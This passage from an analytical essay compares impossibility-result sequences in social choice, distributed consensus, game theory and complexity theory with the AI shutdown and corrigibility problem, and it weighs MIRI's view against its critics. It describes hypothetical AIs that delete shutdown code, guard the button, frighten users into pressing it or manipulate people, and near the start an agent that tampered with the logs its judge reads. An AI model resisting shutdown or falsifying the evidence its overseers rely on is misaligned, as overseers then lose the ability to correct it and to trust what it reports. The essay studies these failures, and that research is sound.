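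A fixed judge is reliable only if the agent can't tamper with the evidence either. The agent that deleted the markers never touched the detector, but it controlled the logs that the detector read. Protecting the evidence becomes harder as the agent takes over more of the system. The judge also stays as capable as it was at the start, while the agents it judges improve.

Some researchers also want to reduce the fixed part. Zhang and colleagues kept their system's rules for choosing and archiving agents fixed because of limited computing power, and they suggest letting future agents rewrite these rules too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent already let agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues would also like agents to retrain the language model itself. A retrained model is a successor too, and it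 may behave in ways that tests of the old model did not cover.

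## Sequences of impossibility results whose outcome is known

Cascades in other fields are older than those about agents. Researchers have followed three to an end: those on voting, on agreement among unreliable computers, and on players who learn about each other. A fourth, on whether P equals NP, is still open after fifty years.

### Voting after Arrow's theorem

Majority voting doesn't always produce a ranking, though it is the obvious candidate for a rule that meets Arrow's four conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

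The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed relaxing part of Arrow's definition of a ranking, the assumption that if society is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, it is also indifferent between X and Z. People often violate this. Someone may be unable to taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee but easily taste a spoonful.

*Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (Gibbard, 2014), written decades before it was published, proves that this escape allows only "liberum veto" oligarchies, named after the old right of any member of the Polish parliament to block a decision. In such an oligarchy, a fixed group of voters gets its way whenever it is unanimous, and society is indifferent whenever the group is divided. If the group has one member, that person is a dictator. If it includes everybody, one dissenter among a million voters is enough to turn a social preference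 into indifference, and in the three-voter example society is indifferent between all the options.

In 1972, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein weakened the requirement further, asking only that society's strict preferences never form a cycle, which is enough to guarantee a best option. They also required that if society is indifferent between X and Y and one voter shifts towards X, society then prefers X. They proved that with at least four voters and three options, some voter must have a veto, meaning that society never prefers Y to X if that voter prefers X to Y.

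Without the condition about ties, a committee of four can use the rule that it prefers X to Y when at least three members do. With three options, the committee's preferences cannot form a cycle. A cycle would have three steps that each need three votes, or nine in total, but a member with a consistent ranking can vote for at most two of the steps, so the four members have at most eight votes. With four options, a cycle needs twelve votes, and each member can vote for three steps. If the members rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The rule therefore rules out cycles only when there are fewer than four options.

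Another escape limits the preferences that voters may have. In 1948 Duncan Black considered options that lie on a line, such as tax rates, and voters with single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. If five voters' favourite rates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, then 30% wins a majority vote against any other rate. The three voters whose favourites are 30% or higher prefer it to any lower rate, and the three whose favourites are 30% or lower prefer it to any higher rate. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the circular rankings above can't be single-peaked. When preferences are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle one of any three options last, but in those rankings A, B and C are each somebody's last choice.

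The escape fails when the options vary in more than one way. Suppose three people start with $100 each and vote on how to divide the money. Each cares only about their own share, and a proposal may waste some of the money.

| Proposal | First person | Second person | Third person | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $100 | $100 | |
| First change | $101 | $101 | $0 | First and second |
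| Second change | $0 | $102 | $1 | Second and third |
| Third change | $1 | $0 | $2 | First and third |

With three voters, a series of changes can each win by two votes to one and still leave everybody much poorer. In 1967 Charles Plott showed that when proposals vary along several dimensions, an unbeatable proposal usually exists only if each voter who wants to move away from it in one direction is matched by another who wants to move in the opposite direction. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that if there is no such proposal, and voters judge proposals by their distance from an ideal point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. Whoever sets the agenda can then choose the result. Dourado's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* cites an article by Michael Levine and Plott on manipulating votes in this way.

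Dourado also quotes Arrow's own statement of his theorem, which begins, "If we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". Arrow's rules receive only rankings, with no information about how strongly one person's preference compares with another's. Suppose the three voters could give scores on a common scale:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 10 | 2 |
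| Third | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 19 | 12 |

Adding up the scores ranks B above A and A above C, with no circle and no dictator, and the order of any two options depends only on the scores for those two. But the rule assumes that a score of 10 means the same thing for everybody. If the third voter's feelings were three times as strong, C would win with 32, and a voter's choices between options don't reveal whether they are. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that scores don't help if nobody can compare one voter's scale with another's, so the rule avoids the impossibility only because it assumes the scales are comparable.

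In *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, Gibbard (2014) attributes the result mainly to the combination of independence and fixity. Independence means options nobody can choose don't affect the choice. Fixity means society chooses by a single preference relation, which stays the same whatever is available. A rule without fixity could choose A from A and B but declare a three-way tie when C is also available. Gibbard argues that Arrow's reasons for independence weaken the case for fixity.

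Arrow's theorem still stands. Each of these escapes has a known price, and nobody is looking for a rule that meets the original conditions.

### Agreement among unreliable computers

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, study computers that have to agree, for instance on whether to record a bank transfer. Each computer starts with a value of 0 or 1, and those that decide must all choose the same value. Both values have to be possible outcomes. Every message arrives exactly once but may take any length of time, the computers have no synchronized clocks, and one of them may stop without warning. They prove that under these assumptions no protocol without random choices can guarantee that even one computer ever decides.

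The other computers can't tell whether a computer has stopped or is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go on without it, it may already have acted on a different decision.

The proof calls a situation bivalent if the computers could still end up deciding either way. It has three steps:

1. Some starting situation is bivalent. Line up the starting situations so that each differs from the next in one computer's value. If none were bivalent, somewhere in the line a situation bound to end in 0 would be next to one bound to end in 1. But if the computer whose value differs stops at once, the others can't tell the two situations apart, so they decide the same way in both.
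2. In any bivalent situation, the network can deliver a waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and leave the situation bivalent. Otherwise there would be two situations, one step apart, in which delivering the message settles the outcome as 0 in one and as 1 in the other. If that step belongs to a different computer from the one receiving the message, the order of the step and the delivery doesn't matter, so an outcome already settled as 0 could become 1. If it belongs to the same computer, suppose that computer pauses. The others have to decide without it, but when it resumes, either outcome could still follow.
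3. The network repeats the second step for every message in turn. Every message arrives, no computer stops, and nobody ever decides.

The impossibility result requires only that a failure be possible, since nothing fails in the run that the proof constructs. Fischer and colleagues also describe a protocol that always works if a majority of the computers are running at the start and none stops later.

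Fischer and colleagues added that their theorem doesn't show that such problems can't be solved in practice. They asked for models with more realistic assumptions about timing, and for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Researchers soon found both. In 1983, the year the theorem was first announced, Michael Ben-Or published a protocol in which computers that see no clear majority toss coins. A run that never reaches a decision is still possible, but its probability is zero. The protocol can be slow, because if ten computers have to toss the same result by luck, the chance is 1 in 512 per round.

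*On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) extended the theorem by examining several features of the system, including timing conditions. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) then studied systems between full synchrony and full asynchrony. In one version, message delays and differences in the computers' speeds have fixed limits, but nobody knows those limits in advance.

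Suppose the longest delay is 5 seconds. A computer can wait 1 second for a reply, then 2, then 4, then 8, and from then on it no longer mistakes a slow computer for a stopped one. Its earlier mistakes waste time but needn't cause disagreement if every decision requires a majority. With five computers, any two groups of three share a member, which can report what the earlier group decided. When the paper won a prize in 2007, the distributed computing conference DISC credited it with helping people understand that such systems can stay safe at all times and make progress while the network is stable (DISC, 2007).

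These escapes have limits too. If half the computers may stop, each half must be able to decide without the other, so the two halves may decide differently when messages between them are merely slow. Dwork and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that, in most cases, their protocols tolerate as many faults as any protocol could.

Another way around the impossibility is to give each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the computers it suspects have stopped. A detector can be useful even if it is wrong infinitely often. In *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg (1996) asked how little information a detector can provide and still make consensus possible. Earlier work had shown that a very weak detector is enough if a majority of the computers keep working. With this detector, for each stopped computer, at least one working computer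 eventually suspects it permanently, and there is some working computer that eventually no one suspects again.

Chandra and colleagues proved that every detector sufficient for agreement provides at least this much information. Their proof reuses the idea of a bivalent situation. The computers pool their detectors' reports and use them to simulate possible runs of the protocol. They then look for a point in the simulations where a single computer's step determines the outcome. That computer must still be working, so they can all choose it as leader. *Simple CHT* (2013) describes the minimum as an oracle that eventually names the same working computer to all the others, and gives a new proof of the result for computers that share memory.

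In *The weakest failure detectors to solve certain fundamental problems in distributed computing*, Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues removed the assumption that a majority of the computers keep working. They found the weakest detectors for agreement and several related problems, no matter how many computers stop or when. For agreement, each computer needs a leader and a list of computers to consult. Any two lists must overlap, which prevents two separated groups from deciding differently.

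Databases now use protocols of this kind routinely. They may stall when the network is bad enough, as the 1985 theorem implies.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever and learn about each other. Each player starts with probabilities for the other players' strategies, updates them as the game goes on, and always chooses what looks best. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability, however small, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that eventually nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. This positive probability is called the "grain of truth".

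It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in it possible. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their set contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever probabilities a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also in the set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this is no longer true if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

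The set of all computable strategies also fails, because the best reply to the whole set may not be computable. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so each tries to predict the other. No program can predict every other program, because one of them could run the predictor and then do the opposite.

John Nachbar turned the difficulty into a theorem in 1997 and extended it in 2005. For a class of repeated games that includes matching pennies, he proved that no set of strategies meets four conditions:

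- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: the set also contains simple variations of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- Purity: for every strategy that randomizes, the set has one that doesn't, and that only makes moves to which the random one gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player has a nearly best reply in the set.

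In 2001 Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young proved a different theorem by adding tiny random amounts to the payoffs. A player who maximizes expected payoff will randomize only if two moves look exactly equally good, and after the random changes such a tie has probability zero. In matching pennies, players who don't randomize either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way out by introducing reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's probabilistic logic. A user gives the oracle a program, an input and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p. The program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. If the program might run forever,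 the oracle can assign the probability of that happening to either output.

A program can ask an oracle whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is wrong again. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly 50%.

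Leike and colleagues use the set of all strategies that a program with access to one reflective oracle can carry out. This set contains every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. To choose between two moves, a player works out their values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(first) − V(second) + 1)/2. The player then asks the oracle whether this probability is above a half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player chooses the first move. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly a half and the oracle may answer at random. The player therefore never has to establish that two values are exactly equal, which no finite calculation could do in general.

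The set contradicts neither theorem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it lacks purity, because it contains a contrarian strategy that goes through a list of all programs and in round t does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for program t. Every strategy that doesn't randomize is on the list, and in the round for its program, the contrarian strategy gives its move zero probability. The theorem about random payoffs doesn't apply because it needs changes by arbitrary real numbers, which the set doesn't allow. The oracle can also influence players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equal in value.

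Leike and colleagues show by counterexample that a grain of truth is not always enough for players to reach an equilibrium. Two players don't know that they are playing matching pennies, and each strongly believes that departing from a particular routine will mean earning nothing ever again. One always shows heads, and the other repeats heads, heads, tails. The player who wins when the coins match wins two thirds of the time. The other could do better by changing routine, but neither risks experimenting. Their remedy is Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible world at random, weighted by the probability the player currently gives it, acts for a while as though that world were real, and then picks again. Players who do this explore enough to approach an equilibrium, even in an unknown game.

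The 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved the original case, in which the game is known and the players simply do what looks best. Wyeth and colleagues found this gap and supplied the proof.

The solution has two drawbacks. No program can compute a reflective oracle, and Leike and colleagues prove only that some reflective oracle is limit computable. This means that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, without anyone knowing when they have. The program fills in a growing table. At stage k it answers the first k questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, checks the answers by running the programs the questions are about for k steps, and backtracks if the answers don't fit the results. Logical induction also gives its guarantees only in the limit.

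All the players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can disagree about programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle, although the assumption seems reasonable to them for an agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. The problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it now has a solution, but strangers who reason separately may not share an oracle.

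### Barriers to proving P different from NP

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but large ones seem hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. The impossibility results here concern methods of proof.

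In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay gave every program access to the same oracle, a device that answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions in one step. They showed that P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. For example, suppose that for each length, an oracle recognizes either one secret password or none. A program that receives the password can confirm it with one question, but a program that has to find out whether a 100-bit password exists may need about 10³⁰ questions. Since the answer depends on the oracle, a proof that "relativizes", meaning it would work unchanged with any oracle, can't settle whether P equals NP. Many early proofs in complexity theory relativize.

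Researchers turned to studying the inner workings of circuits, which an oracle hides. In the early 1980s they proved that small circuits with a fixed number of layers can't compute whether the number of 1s in their input is odd. If we fix most of the inputs at random, the output of such a circuit usually stops depending on the rest, but whether the number of 1s is odd still depends on them.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the limits of this approach in 1994. They called a proof natural if it relies on a property that many functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that a program can check quickly from a table of the function's values. Most cryptographers believe that pseudorandom functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no fast test can tell apart from random ones. Such a property would provide a fast test, because many random functions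 would pass it and every pseudorandom function would fail. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem in NP is too hard for all small circuits, and showing this is the usual way to try to prove that P and NP differ.

To get around these barriers, researchers next replaced logical formulas with polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x, which also have values when x and y are numbers other than 0 and 1. Around 1990 this method produced theorems that don't relativize, and researchers later combined it with older arguments that aren't natural. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson identified a new barrier, algebrization. They let programs consult a polynomial version of the oracle as well, and showed that the known proofs by this method still work. They also proved that no proof that still works under this change can separate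 P from NP.

In 2010 Ryan Williams gave the first proof that ACC circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, and his proof gets past all three barriers. NEXP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. ACC circuits are small circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can also compute remainders. Williams found an algorithm that decides whether an ACC circuit ever outputs 1 somewhat faster than trying every input. He then showed that if ACC circuits could solve all of NEXP, this small speedup would let computers solve some problems faster than a known theorem allows.

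The result is very far from the original question, since NEXP is much larger than NP and ACC circuits are much weaker than general ones. But it shows that a proof can avoid the known barriers. Nobody knows whether this method can be extended to answer the original question.

### How the finished sequences differ from the open one

In the voting sequence, weakening the same demand kept producing new impossibility theorems, and the rules that the weaker versions permitted were nearly as bad as dictatorship. Acceptable rules came from changing the rule's input, either by limiting the opinions people hold or by adding information about how strongly they hold them. Distributed computing went better because the weakened demands were still useful. A bank can accept a protocol that decides with probability 1, or one that decides as soon as the network recovers. Theorists could also prove how much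 information about failures any solution needs, so they knew when to stop looking for one that needed less.

A construction resolved the grain of truth problem. It meets the conditions that people wanted but violates purity, a technical premise that few would miss, and relies on an oracle that all the players share. The sequence about P and NP has produced neither a construction nor an exact account of what must be given up. Each barrier rules out a family of proofs but leaves open whether P equals NP.

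## Deep obstruction or immature formalism

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from the many failed proposals for solving the shutdown problem. MIRI, which did much of the early work, takes the failures as a sign that high capability and acceptance of correction conflict in any agent. Critics reply that the failed proposals came from a small group that modelled agents in one way.

### MIRI's argument

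MIRI makes its case in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The piece describes a programmer and a more experienced computer scientist who suggest one fix after another. The programmer would write a few lines of code that swap the AI's normal utility function for a shutdown function when somebody presses the shutdown button. But until the swap, the AI judges everything by its normal function, so it deletes the code or guards the button.

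The computer scientist's suggestions repeat the early steps of the utility indifference cascade. Combining the two utility functions gives the AI a reason to cause or prevent a button press. Scaling them to be equally attractive works only until the AI has a setback. The next idea leads the AI to frighten its user into pressing the button whenever it has a setback, which is a form of managing the news.

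The mathematicians at MIRI's workshops included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but they found no really good idea. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* argues that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, a simple version of it would probably appear in simple models. Difficulties appear everywhere in those models, so they will probably appear in reality too, where extra complications make nothing easier. A footnote compares the models to the textbook exercise of a perfect sphere rolling down a smooth slope, because anyone who can't solve that exercise will have more trouble with a realistic one.

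*"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, from the same resources, gives a reason to expect the difficulties to persist. Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, often through plans nobody foresaw, and an AI that is good at this can also find ways around its programmers' constraints. MIRI therefore calls corrigibility "anti-natural" and expects that trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil one or the other. This informal argument for a deep obstruction doesn't depend on the failed fixes.

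MIRI also regrets presenting the problem as one about shutdown. The button gives the AI one yes-or-no answer about what people want, and an AI that learns its goals from people would need many such answers. Such an AI could go wrong by removing the mechanism that adjusts its goals, by manipulating people into expressing wishes that are easy to satisfy, or by predicting what it will eventually learn and then ignoring further protests. The last is the problem of fully updated deference. If the failures with a single button carry over to this kind of learning, they count against a much larger class of designs.

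MIRI concedes that the search is not exhaustive. People have worked far less on this problem than on string theory, and nobody has offered its researchers the seven-figure salaries available for making AI more capable.

The claim that these failures are the main source of MIRI's confidence comes from *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025), a forum post by someone who worked on the book's website. It does not appear in the published resources. Raemon recalls a sentence from an earlier draft to the effect that the technical intuitions MIRI gained from this work were the real reason for its strong confidence that the problem is hard. MIRI cut the sentence, but Raemon thinks it belonged in the book, along with an admission that this much confidence looks strange from outside.

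A reader objected that nobody should have to rely on intuitions they can't inspect when the question is human extinction. Raemon replied that experts often have such intuitions and that the essays were an attempt to spell them out. Raemon also thinks people don't need to be as confident as MIRI to conclude that building superintelligence now is reckless.

### The critics' replies

One objection in the comments under *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* is that the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues covers only agents that behave like expected utility maximizers, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. The usual argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms, including completeness, acts as if it maximizes expected utility. One commenter calls this framework a dead end because it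 ignores the energy that real agents need to compute and separates beliefs from goals more cleanly than real minds do. A simple model with these assumptions may make an ordinary problem look unsolvable.

A defender of the framework answered that it is the best available theory of rational agents and the foundation of game theory and much of economics. The defender compared it to Newton's theory of gravity, which also has gaps, though nobody would throw out one of its predictions for that reason. Critics replied that physicists know where Newton's theory breaks down, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for when an agent will act like an expected utility maximizer. People, animals and language models often don't. For example, we should doubt the theory when it predicts that someone will break a firmly held principle for a tiny gain.

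Another participant challenged the critics to describe a very intelligent agent that doesn't fit the framework, has goals that a button can switch, and avoids the known failures. Somebody suggested Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences, but noted that these agents also need a decision rule and that only some rules keep them safe to shut down. Others argued that a capable agent might rewrite itself to remove any exploitable preferences.

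One participant suspected that building a useful agent outside the framework would be harder than finding a clever trick within it. A critic thought this was a reasonable starting assumption but said the papers and the record of failures suggest that no such trick exists. The critic and MIRI agree about the failures, but MIRI takes them as evidence against corrigible agents in general, while the critic takes them as evidence against using expected utility maximizers. The critic's objection is weaker today than in 2015, because Thornley's First Theorem assumes neither complete preferences nor numerical scores.

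A different commenter compared the evidence to an old argument that neural networks would never work. The argument used the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of model can label in every possible way. Roughly, the gap between a model's error rates on training examples and on new ones is at most √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. If d is 100 and n is 10,000, the gap is at most about 10 percentage points. If d is a million and n is 50,000, the formula gives about 450 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, but large networks often do well on new examples anyway.

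The formula was correct, but people took the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. The comparison fits MIRI's step from simple models to real AI, since a simple model can leave out whatever makes the real system work. It fits the failed designs less well, because the agent that builds an arm to press its own button misbehaves in the model itself, which is worse than lacking a guarantee.

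The same commenter said that supporting the book's claim would take about 20 papers like the 2015 one, each in a different setting and with weaker assumptions. Together they would prove impossibility theorems and describe every way around them. Holtman, Carey and Everitt, Thornley, and Nayebi have since produced some of this work, but nobody has a complete list of the ways around their results.

Few people seem to have tried, either. AI Alignment Awards, a contest for work on corrigibility and on goals that generalize badly after training, received 118 submissions across the two problems and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. According to Wilbin's summary of a podcast with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed, and nobody has built a benchmark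 for the idea or trained a model on it.

Harms himself isn't confident that it will work. An agent that is almost corrigible might help people correct its remaining faults, or it might drift away from corrigibility, and he thinks only tests can show which. He doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure that it would drift. A commenter on MIRI's side replied that giving an AI this single goal is the hardest part. Training can't distinguish an AI that wants to be corrected from one that accepts correction for now because it serves some other goal.

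A comment under Arbital's article on utility indifference argues that the whole approach treats a symptom. Corrigibility was supposed to follow from a kind of intellectual humility, since an agent that knows it may be wrong has a reason to accept correction. Indifference only removes one effect of lacking that humility, without modeling the humility itself. The commenter thinks an agent could instead reason properly about its uncertainty over values, or adopt its users' own preferences about when it should shut down. Either would probably solve the switching problem if people could solve the rest of AI control.

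If the commenter is right, we can learn little about corrigibility from the failures of indifference. But the more natural approach also led to a cascade. The off-switch game modelled something very like humility, and it ran into the problems of wrong starting beliefs and fully updated deference.

### How much repeated failure proves

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the shutdown problem has a deep obstruction and that it is solvable, and then learns that seven proposals have failed. If there is an obstruction, all seven were certain to fail. If the problem is solvable and each proposal had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all seven would fail is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The probability of an obstruction therefore rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.48), or about 68%.

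| How the failures are counted | Chance of success per attempt, if the problem is solvable | Probability of an obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven separate attempts | 10% | 68% |
| Seven separate attempts | 2% | 54% |
| One attempt, because all seven share a formalism | 10% | 53% |

Someone who starts out 50% sure of an obstruction, and gives each attempt a 10% chance of succeeding if there is none, would need 28 failures in a row to become 95% sure. With a 2% chance, it would take 146. MIRI's own account doesn't settle the chance per attempt, because the quality of the mathematicians at its workshops suggests a higher one and the small amount of effort suggests a lower one.

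Prior belief in an obstruction affects the conclusion more than the failures do. If each attempt would have a 10% chance of success without an obstruction, seven failures raise a 10% belief in one to 19% and a 90% belief to 95%. MIRI and its critics can therefore agree about every failed proposal and still disagree almost as much as before. Much of MIRI's confidence must come from the argument that corrigibility is anti-natural, or from intuitions not conveyed by the published failures.

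Counting seven related proposals as one attempt is crude, so we could instead suppose that if the problem is solvable, there is an even chance that a solution exists within the formalism all seven used. The chance of seven failures is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.74, and the probability of an obstruction rises to about 57%. Further failures in that formalism can never raise it above two thirds, since they don't test whether a solution exists outside it. An impossibility theorem covering the whole formalism would raise the probability to two thirds at once, but no further.

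Suppose the solution, if there is one, is equally likely to lie in the old formalism or a new one. An eighth failure in the old formalism raises the probability of an obstruction by about 0.8 percentage points. A first failure in the new formalism raises it by about 1.7 points, roughly twice as much.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a failure. If the problem is only to switch an agent from one goal to another without giving it a reason to interfere, then compensating the agent when the button is pressed arguably solves it, and one solution is enough to rule out an obstruction. MIRI also wants the agent to preserve the switching mechanism and install it in its successors, and this design fails to achieve that. Anyone who takes the failures as evidence of an obstruction should therefore say which properties they think conflict.

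### Different formalisms and weaker assumptions

In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, Hossenfelder (2010) lists three reasons why people doubt that progress in physics is possible, one of which is a no-go theorem, and argues that nobody can decide whether a field has reached a real limit. That seems right for agents too, since nobody has a list of all the adequate ways to model one. But some findings should still change how likely it is that a limit is real.

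One test for a deep obstruction is whether the same conflict returns in formalisms that have little in common. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) describes no-go theorems as setting boundaries on the framework in which people prove them. In Dardashti's account, a theorist can give up either the mathematical structure or the physical assumptions.

For example, in the 1960s particle physicists tried to combine the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate one kind of particle to another. Several theorems, the best known by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula in 1967, showed that the two could coexist only without affecting each other. The theorems assumed that the symmetries formed a Lie algebra, the usual mathematical structure for continuous symmetries. In the early 1970s, physicists tried a broader structure, which allows operations that turn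 matter particles into force particles, and found a combination they called supersymmetry. Experiments haven't found supersymmetry in nature, but the obstacle had come from taking the Lie algebra for granted.

The limits of computation seem to be a deep obstruction. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Church used a calculus of functions and Turing an imaginary machine with a paper tape. Every realistic model of computation since then has had the same limit, so we take it to be a fact about computation rather than about a particular formalism.

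Formalisms that look different can share the feature that causes a failure. The incentive to manage the news appears with the 2015 compensation, with fixed weights and with Thornley's Timestep Dominance. All three leave out the actual probability of a press, so this is closer to one failure than to three. The procrastination paradox is better evidence of a deep obstruction, because it still arises when probabilities replace proofs.

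It also helps to check whether later impossibility results need fewer assumptions than earlier ones. If each escape from a theorem gives up a condition and the next theorem holds without it, the conflict probably doesn't depend on that condition. *Demolishing prejudices to get to the foundations* (2018) points out that some no-go theorems assume no particular scientific theory, only measurements and relations between them. Such a theorem can rule out an assumption for all future theories as well as present ones.

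Bell's theorem is an example of a deep obstruction. Two distant experimenters each choose between two measurements, and a formula combines the correlations between their results into one number. If each result depends only on local causes, the number can't be above 2. Quantum theory predicts values up to about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2. A new theory can't restore local causes of this kind, whatever mathematics it uses.

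Even so, a theorem with weak assumptions may not answer the question someone wants to ask. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that results like Bell's become no-go theorems only when we add a purpose. They lose their force if we ask which classical machines people could build to reproduce quantum statistics, because two ordinary computers can do it if they are allowed to exchange messages. Likewise, a theorem about an agent that acts alone on its preferences may not apply to one whose operators also control its hardware.

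When each new theorem in a sequence needs an extra assumption, this suggests that the formalism is immature, since critics have to assume more to block each escape. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013) makes this kind of complaint about quantum theory, describing a long chain of no-go theorems whose conditions are controversial and hard to justify.

The shutdown theorems are a mixed case. Thornley's First Theorem assumes much less than the 2015 theorems, but his other two assume completeness again. Nayebi's first proposition adds a tampering action that by definition has a higher value than any honest plan. When one theorem drops an assumption of another but adds a new one, there is no simple way to say which of the two assumes less.

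### Tracing a failure to one assumption

In *Proofs and Refutations*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how mathematicians handled counterexamples to Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, under which the number of corners minus edges plus faces should equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Some mathematicians protected the formula by declaring that the hollow cube wasn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. He preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. The usual proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This fails for the hollow cube because its surface is in two pieces. The proof had assumed that the stretching is possible, and the formula is correct once mathematicians state that assumption as a condition.

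The same procedure works on impossibility results. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that no hidden properties of particles could explain the apparent randomness of quantum measurements, but in 1952 David Bohm constructed a theory in which they do. Bell later showed that von Neumann's proof assumed that hidden properties obey a rule for adding measurement results, which quantum theory obeys only on average. *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* mentions that Bell's famous paper begins by discussing why the earlier theorems fell short.

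If a failure can be traced to one assumption, the next step is to build a model without it and check whether the desired properties all hold at once. This has partly worked for the Löbian obstacle, since agents that reason with probabilities don't face it. But theorists have not yet shown that such agents reliably approve of good successors, so it is still unclear whether removing the assumption solves the problem or replaces it with another.

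The assumption must also be one that people can drop without losing something they want. An agent with no preferences about how well it does its task would avoid Thornley's Second Theorem, but it would be useless. Usefulness is one of the conflicting properties, so this part of the conflict doesn't come from the formalism. Completeness is different, since nobody wants an agent to have complete preferences for their own sake. If dropping completeness makes agents safe to shut down without losing much else, the Second Theorem is mainly a result about completeness. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences anyway, the conflict is deeper.

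### Measuring the cost and counting the failures

When an obstruction is deep, theorists can often find exactly how closely the goal can be approached, or what it would take to reach it. Quantum mechanics forbids a machine that makes perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery designed one that makes two imperfect copies, each of which matches the original with a score of 5/6, where 1 is perfect. Physicists later proved that no machine treating all states alike can do better. In distributed computing, theorists found the least information about failures that computers need to reach agreement. Exact limits like these settle whether a better method exists.

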